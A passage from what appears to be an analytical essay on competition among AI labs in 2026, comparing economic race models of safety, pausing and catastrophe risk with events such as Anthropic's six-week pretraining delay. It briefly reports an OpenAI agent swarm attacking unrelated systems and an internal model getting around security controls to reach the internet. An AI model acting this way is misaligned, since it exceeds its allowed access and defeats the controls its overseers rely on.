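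Meta can also use its chips even if it never regains the lead. It told investors in January 2025 that a new AI system had improved the quality of its advertisements by 8% on the measures it tested, and that it could switch servers bought for generative AI to its core business. Much of Meta's spending would therefore still bring in revenue if it lost, whereas in most race models a losing follower has wasted its money. This makes it cheaper for Meta to stay in the race.

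### OpenAI and Google after Anthropic pulled ahead

Anthropic's lead in 2026 began among business customers and programmers. In late 2025, the investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic held 40% of the business market, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. OpenAI disputed the figures and noted that Menlo had invested in Anthropic. But by spring 2026, OpenAI executives were describing Anthropic's success as a problem.

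In March 2026, Simo told OpenAI staff that Anthropic's gains should be a "wake-up call" and that the company was acting as if it were in a code red. Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise* reported that managers were picking out less important projects to cut. About a week later, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, its video app, even though it had reached the top of Apple's App Store the previous autumn.

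OpenAI also had other reasons to close Sora. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) reports that the app was unprofitable, used a lot of computing power, and exposed the company to copyright and safety disputes before a possible stock market listing. OpenAI might have closed it without pressure from Anthropic. Simo's remarks explain the new focus on coding and business better than they explain why OpenAI closed Sora in particular.

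OpenAI's code red over Gemini 3 may have made it harder to catch up with Anthropic in agents. In December OpenAI put off some work on agents to improve ChatGPT, and by March it was trying to close Anthropic's lead. The delay was short and affected agents less than advertising, so it can't account for much of that lead. Still, a lab with limited computing power that responds to one rival may fall behind another, which can't happen in a model with only two firms.

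Google DeepMind formed a "strike team" to improve its coding models, according to reporting by The Information that Sherwood News summarised. In a memo to staff, Brin wrote of closing the gap to win the "final sprint". The team wanted to build AI that could improve itself. Capital Brief's *Google launches strike team to improve AI coding models* adds that Brin and DeepMind's chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, took part. Brin's phrase suggests he saw a finish line, as in the stage races. But in most of those races a follower works less when it is behind, whereas Google was telling its staff to work more urgently.

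Some researchers have moved to rival labs. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize for his work at DeepMind, left for Anthropic, and Fortune's AI editor thought he would have done so only for a better scientific opportunity. If the best researchers prefer to work at the leading lab, a follower has to work harder just to keep the gap from widening, an effect the race models leave out.

A clear lead seldom lasted long. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol within weeks of Anthropic's Fable 5. The Decoder reported that in OpenAI's published results for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding agents, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8%, Anthropic's more restricted Claude Mythos 5 88.0% and Fable 5 84.3%. Google caught up with OpenAI at the end of September. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) had already described leaders losing their position every few months. No lead had yet become secure, which contradicts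 epsilon-preemption, in which any head start settles the race.

The economic models disagree most about whether a new leader keeps pushing, and Anthropic's behaviour offers some evidence. METR found that progress at Anthropic accelerated, which would be unusual for a coasting leader. This fits the two-stage race and the races for a secure lead better than the step-by-step model. But METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, so Anthropic could have made faster progress without trying harder. Its lead was also short, and a leader with rivals just behind has little chance to coast.

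### Which labs have given up?

Google, Meta and OpenAI all had enough money to keep going after they fell behind, so smaller labs are a fairer test of the prediction that followers drop out.

| Lab | Main source of money | Response to falling behind |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Search and other businesses | Merged its AI labs and caught up |
| Meta | Advertising | Planned to spend more |
| Moonshot | Outside investors | Kept training large models and released Kimi K3 |
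| 01.AI | Outside investors, including Alibaba | Stopped building its own models |
| Aleph Alpha | Outside investors | Moved to software and consulting |
| xAI | Its owner, SpaceX | Leased computing power to Anthropic |

The Chinese start-up 01.AI is the clearest case of a lab that quit. The investor Kai-Fu Lee founded it in 2023 to build frontier models, and it reached a valuation of $1 billion. According to The Next Web, Lee gave up the race after DeepSeek's open-weight releases made training models uneconomic. He said only companies with "essentially bottomless balance sheets" could still justify the cost. 01.AI now adapts open models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and others for business customers.

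The retreat began before R1, though. Lee was already defending the company's restructuring on 7 January 2025, in the KrASIA interview *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI’s pivot*. He argued that a start-up could not survive by buying more chips to train large models. KrASIA also reported, without naming them, that two of China's six leading AI start-ups had cut back their pre-training teams during 2024. DeepSeek's earlier open models may have influenced these decisions, but R1 came too late to do so and probably confirmed a choice Lee had already made.

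01.AI may have quit because catching up would have cost more than it was worth, as in Grossman and Shapiro's race. The reward for imitators in Reinganum's model seems at least as important here, because 01.AI could build its business on DeepSeek's model without paying to train its own. It would not have had that option if DeepSeek had held the same lead with a closed model.

Aleph Alpha, a German start-up once seen as a European rival to OpenAI, left the market for large language models in 2024. According to The Decoder, its chief executive, Jonas Andrulis, said that having a European model was not enough to justify the investment. The company had announced more than $500 million of funding in 2023, about as much as Meta earned in operating profit every two days at the end of 2024.

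In April 2026 Aleph Alpha formed an alliance with Cohere. Fortune (2026) described the deal as part of efforts to build "sovereign" AI, which gives countries an alternative to American and Chinese technology. In the step-by-step model, firms whose products differ have less reason to race each other. A government that wants control of its data may accept a weaker AI model, so a lab that serves such customers can stay in business without matching the leaders.

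It is less clear whether xAI, Elon Musk's AI lab, has given up anything. SpaceX bought it in February 2026 and in May agreed to rent computing power to Anthropic. Anthropic is to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing, quoted in Willison (2026). Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick called the deal a blow to the idea that Grok, xAI's model, would stay at the frontier.

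The deal also has a technical explanation. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reports that the data centre's mixture of chips made it poorly suited to training Grok, and that xAI would train its best models at the newer Colossus 2. Anthropic could still use the older site to serve customers. But according to the filing, Anthropic also has access to Colossus 2, so unsuitable chips explain only part of the deal.

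The lease fits the reasoning of Budd, Harris and Vickers, who found that the gap between two firms tends to widen when widening it raises their joint payoff. If a chip earns more at Anthropic than at xAI, both companies gain when Anthropic rents it, even though this helps the leader pull further ahead. Either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX could still use the chips later to try to catch up with Anthropic.

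Moonshot shows how hard it is to predict who will drop out. In March 2025 Lee expected China's industry to consolidate around DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance (TechNode, 2025). Moonshot, like 01.AI, was one of the six leading start-ups and faced the same shock from DeepSeek. Lee did not include it in his list, but it released Kimi K3 sixteen months later.

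## Does the prediction change if racing endangers everyone?

In the races described so far, the worst outcome for a firm is losing. If advanced AI could cause a disaster that ends every lab's profits, each lab would also have a reason to want the whole field to slow down. In most models that include such a disaster, the danger alone doesn't stop the race. But it can lead a lab to pause when it gets ahead.

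### Trading safety for speed

In an influential early model, published by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in 2016, several teams race to build a powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

Suppose two equally skilled labs compete for a prize of 100. A careful lab has a 5% chance of causing a disaster if it wins, and a hasty one has a 25% chance. A hasty lab always beats a careful one, two labs that make the same choice have an even chance, and a disaster leaves both with nothing. If both are careful, each expects 47.5. Either could expect 75 by rushing alone, so both rush. Each then expects 37.5, and the risk of disaster is five times as high.

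As in Reinganum's race, much depends on what the loser gets. If the loser received 60 when its rival succeeded, two careful labs would expect 76 each, and a lab that rushed would expect only 75. Armstrong and his co-authors found that the danger increases when teams are more hostile to each other or know more about each other's capabilities, and that extra teams can also increase it.

In 2026 Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn added market structure to this kind of model. According to Gan's summary, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed. Firms choose only once in both models, so neither can be used to predict what a lab does when a rival catches up.

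There is evidence that real races reduce quality. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied biologists who compete to be first to publish the structure of a protein, work whose quality can be measured objectively. The most promising proteins attracted more competitors, and scientists finished those structures faster but did them less well. The pattern was weaker among researchers whose jobs depended less on publishing first, which suggests that competition caused some of the haste. But other scientists can redo a poor protein structure, and people might take more care if one mistake could ruin everyone, including themselves.

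### When would profit-seeking firms stop?

In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms react to each other. They advance at the same speed, and each chooses when to stop for good. A firm's progress raises its own profit and lowers its rival's. The disaster hazard depends on the more advanced firm's technology and comes from developing it, not from using it. Once both firms have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning profits.

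A firm that advances a little further raises all its future profits by some percentage, but it also risks losing all of them. It therefore wants to stop when the hazard rate reaches the rate at which its profits would grow.

Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 20% a year, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 10%. The hazard rate starts at 2.5% a year and doubles every year, so it reaches 20% after three years. If the firms can see each other's progress, both stop at that point. Neither has to rely on the other's goodwill, because even pulling away from a rival that has stopped isn't worth the risk. With other profit functions, firms may stop earlier, but never later than the equivalent point.

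In the example, there is still a 22% chance that the disaster happens within those three years. If the firms decided together, they would stop after two years, with a 10% chance of disaster, because they would also count the profit that each takes from the other.

Firms can race much further if they are slow to notice that a rival has stopped. The firm that stops first loses ground until its rival notices, and the danger continues in the meantime. Suppose the hazard rate is constant at 25% a year, the interest rate is 15% and the effects on profit are the same as before. If a firm takes more than five years on average to notice that its rival has stopped, there is an equilibrium in which both race until disaster strikes. If firms are ten times as impatient, a delay of six months is enough. With faster detection, both firms eventually stop, but each would prefer the other to stop first, so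 they still race somewhat too far.

Firms may also suspect that their rival would never stop, whatever the danger. Fudenberg and Koh find that if trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With more trust, the firms may stop immediately or keep racing until disaster, depending on what they expect of each other.

Better monitoring doesn't always help when trust is limited. In one illustration, the hazard rate is 100% a year, and each firm thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival is the kind that would stop. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 years on average to arrive, both firms stopping immediately is an equilibrium. If news arrives sooner, each firm would rather continue until it has seen the other stop, so stopping immediately is no longer an equilibrium. Cooperation becomes possible again when news takes less than about seven months, because a firm that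 stops first can then expect a sensible rival to follow soon.

### When would a leader wait for safety to catch up?

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a later paper by the same economists, firms can slow down, pause and restart. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a lab at full speed. A disaster is possible only while the best AI is ahead of safety research, so a pause removes the danger only once safety research has caught up.

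Whether labs race or pace then depends on the disaster hazard. The table applies the paper's formulas to the earlier growing-market example, where one step forward raises a lab's profit by 50% and cuts its rival's by a sixth. It assumes that a lab at full speed takes one step a year and that the hazard rate is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety.

| Speed of safety research, as a share of a lab's full speed | Hazard rate at which labs can only race | Hazard rate at which labs may race or pace | Hazard rate at which labs can only pace |
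|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Below 17% a year | 17% to 30% | Above 30% |
| 50% | Below 11% a year | 11% to 20% | Above 20% |
| 80% | Below 4.5% a year | 4.5% to 8% | Above 8% |

In the lowest range, a lab gains by breaking away even if its rival would have kept pacing. In the middle range, both labs would earn more by pacing, but neither can bring that about alone. In one of the paper's examples, a leader whose rival will always race earns about 1.5% less by slowing down until the rival catches up than by continuing to race. In the highest range, a lab earns more by slowing down for a while, even if its rival will always race. Faster safety research favours pacing because labs give up less growth by waiting for it.

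These thresholds are so high that two labs could face a one-in-ten chance of disaster every year and still race, because the model counts only their profits. According to the paper, pacing would be easier to sustain if the labs also cared about the harm to everyone else.

In the pacing equilibrium, the follower races until it draws level, because the hazard depends on the best AI and a follower adds no danger while it is behind. The leader may pause until either safety research or its rival catches up. Once the firms are level and safety research has caught up, both advance at the pace of safety research.

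This nearly reverses the predictions of the stage races, in which a leader speeds up, its follower slows down, and both work hardest when they are level. So a leader that cuts its research after pulling ahead might be worried about the danger rather than complacent about its rivals.

Even in the pacing equilibrium, both firms race if AI is already far ahead of safety research, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long. Nobody has a good measure of how far ahead real AI is.

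Hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain because they let a lab race in secret. For the middle row of the table and an interest rate of 30%, pacing fails at hazard rates below 11% a year even if new capabilities are visible immediately. At 12%, it survives only if new capabilities become visible within about six months. At 15%, it survives a delay of more than two and a half years, and above 20%, it can survive any delay. The paper suggests that outside evaluators working inside a lab, such as METR's staff, could shorten the delay.

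### Why might a shared disaster deter nobody?

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that even an enormous danger would not slow a race. Tan studies the choice of when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do all the mental work that people do.

Suppose the first of two players to deploy AGI has an 80% chance of winning 100 and a 20% chance of causing a disaster in which each player loses 1,000. The first player expects to lose 120 and the second expects to lose 200. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but going first is worth 80 more than going second. If each player lost 10,000 in the disaster instead, the expected losses would be 1,920 and 2,000, and the difference would still be 80. The size of the disaster doesn't affect this difference because both players suffer the same loss whoever goes first.

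Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which players deploy despite an expected loss. The region widens as the potential disaster becomes more severe, because the outcome gets worse but the players' behaviour doesn't change.

Tan proposes either making whoever deploys legally liable for the damage to both players or requiring the winner to share the prize. In the example, an equal split would remove the advantage of going first. Tan accepts that no court could collect damages after human extinction, but argues that the prospect of liability would still discourage unsafe deployment.

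Tan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* differ mainly on what happens if one side holds back. In Tan's model, the rival deploys anyway, so restraint achieves nothing. In *Racing to Ruin*, when a firm stops and its rival sees this, the rival soon prefers to stop too, so restraint can prevent the disaster. Which model fits AI better depends on whether labs can observe each other and whether a rival would respond.

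The cancellation also requires the danger to be the same whichever lab deploys first. If a lab thinks a disaster is less likely when it deploys first than when its rival does, it has another reason to hurry. Several labs could believe this at once, but at most one would be right.

### How much slower would a common rule be?

Gan estimates how much competition shortens the period described earlier, which ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses what share of its computing power to devote to capability research. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. Under a common rule, they all devote the same share, set to maximise their joint payoff.

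| Arrangement | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab slows to the common-rule pace | 0.06% for that lab, 35% for its rivals | 69 months for that lab, about 20 for its rivals | 57% |
| Common rule with at most a 12-month delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on the delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

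The racing figures are assumptions. Gan takes the 18 months, the 75% and the number of labs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumes the 50% research share, and calculates that for this to be a lab's best choice, a one-year head start must multiply its odds of beating each rival by 2.5. The model therefore doesn't show that labs will race this fast.

The benefit of a common rule also depends on the assumed danger. If racing carried a 25% risk of catastrophe, a common rule would cut that to about 4%. If the assumed risk from racing is below roughly 12%, the 50% share is not an equilibrium at any strength of contest. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%, although he argues that the figure for a full-speed race should be higher than these general estimates.

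One lab's restraint achieves only about 27% of what the common rule does, because each lab creates a third of the danger. If one lab's share almost disappeared and its rivals carried on as before, the probability of catastrophe would fall to about 61%. The rivals actually slow down somewhat, which lowers the probability to 57%.

Competition also undoes some of the benefit of safety work. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, racing labs would raise their research share to 75%, and the probability of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. With the same safety spending, a common rule on research would lower it to 4%. For this reason, Gan doubts that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence would slow the race. The six AI and chip companies that signed it in September 2026 promised audits and internal controls but did not agree to limit their speed.

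Labs in Gan's model keep the same research share throughout, so they can't respond when the gap changes. His results are about the overall harm from competition, not what a lab does after a rival's breakthrough.

### Do people take more risks when they fall behind?

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people respond when a rival takes risks. They analysed the choices of 338 people who played online in pairs, each running a company in a technology race. In each round, a player chose safe development, which advanced one step, or unsafe development, which advanced one and a half steps and paid more right away. The race lasted nine rounds on average, and whoever was ahead at the end won a prize.

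Unsafe choices also raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback and lose everything. A player who always chose unsafe development faced a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of such a setback, depending on the version of the game.

Both predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns, which is a weaker test because some patterns turn up by chance.

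Players copied each other's risks, and this was the clearest pattern. When a player was level with a rival and had just played safe, an unsafe move by the rival nearly doubled the odds that the player's next move would be unsafe. The statistical evidence for this was strong in both full analyses (p = 0.001 and 0.002).

The evidence about falling behind is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, being one step further ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter. That result was barely significant in one full analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). The coefficients also imply that, among players who had just made an unsafe move against a safe rival, those further ahead were slightly more likely to make another.

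In the experiment, a player's risks endangered only that player, so it doesn't test the models of shared disaster. It still suggests that labs might relax their precautions after seeing a rival do so, whether or not they are behind. A shared danger might make people more careful, or it might make care seem pointless if a reckless rival could ruin them anyway.

### Is Anthropic behaving like a worried leader?

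Heads of leading labs have described much the same problem as the one in the models. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and said "I think so". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that it would be better for the world but thought an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

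In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to slow down because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, whatever its rivals did. But he said limits on the pace of progress would need coordination, first among companies in democratic countries and then with other governments.

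Anthropic went further in the autumn. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Amodei's announcement that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits what people intend. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

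Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that Anthropic might extend the delay and was moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security, after already moving dozens. Anthropic had taken a clear lead earlier in the year, so the delay looks like the pacing equilibrium, in which the leader holds back while followers catch up. The delay fits the step-by-step model less well, because the leader in that model stops when it has nothing more to gain, whereas Amodei said the reason was danger.

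But the delay is small. In Gan's model, a lab that arrives six weeks after two evenly matched rivals has about a 31% chance of winning the prize instead of 33%. Its delay would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 74%. If all three labs delayed by six weeks, the probability would fall to about 72%.

A short delay is also weak evidence that a lab has stopped racing. A lab already moving at its best speed loses very little by slowing down slightly, because the gains and losses from a small change roughly cancel at that speed. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, which suggests investors didn't expect the delay to do much harm. Unconfirmed rumours that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption may also have affected the price.

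Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman responded the same day with an essay proposing shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September because an internal model had got around security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet. That delay came before Anthropic's, so it can't have been a response to it.

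The influence may have run the other way. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic could wait partly because OpenAI had lost about as much time and Chinese labs were falling behind. If so, we can infer little from the delay about what Anthropic would do if a rival were close behind and moving at full speed.

### Restraint or self-interest?

Another commenter asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the six weeks on the next stage of their training anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out from the announcement. Evaluators inside the company could check whether Anthropic had changed its plans and what it did with the computing power it freed.

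Amodei has proposed regulation that would require more of the industry than Anthropic is doing alone. Nolan reports that Amodei wants labs to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, while Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. In Gan's model, one lab's restraint has little effect, so a lab that sincerely wanted everyone to slow down would behave like this. A lab that wanted credit for caution without giving up its lead would behave the same way.

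A common rule would also suit a leader's commercial interests. If every lab slows equally, each keeps the same chance of winning, and the leader stays ahead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* mentions critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. The rule could still make everyone safer. A better test of Anthropic's sincerity would be whether it supports rules that burden it more than its rivals.

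In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defends staying at the front as part of a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company sets standards that others copy because job applicants and customers expect them. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. He also writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.

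Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence to lead the race to the top, and that this draws other labs into both races. This is a bad bargain if, as he believes, Anthropic's own standards are still far too low. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company can influence others from second place.

The models support part of this criticism, since a careful lab that catches up with its rivals can spur them to work harder. But none of the models includes the spread of good practices from one lab to another, so they can't be used to judge whether that benefit outweighs the extra speed.

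### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Some labs have made their precautions depend on the state of the race. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to acknowledge any such change publicly.

In the pacing equilibria, the threat that the other firm will race in response helps keep each firm from racing. OpenAI's clause could deter rivals in a similar way, but only if a rival expected to lose by triggering it. A reckless rival might not care. In the experiment, players who saw an unsafe move tended to follow it with one of their own. If several labs adopted such clauses, a single careless release could weaken safeguards across the industry.

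In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell short with one that depends partly on its position in the race. Under the new policy, it would delay development if it both considered itself the leader and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. In his November essay, Amodei promises more broadly that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely, but he leaves that judgement to the company.

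A promise to delay that depends on having a lead resembles what the leader does in the pacing equilibrium, but in that equilibrium level firms also hold back. Under Anthropic's policy, the reason to delay weakens as a rival draws level, which is when the stage races and the step-by-step model predict that firms will push hardest to get ahead. Labs also see only each other's released models, so two nearly level labs could each decide that the other is ahead and should be the one to wait.
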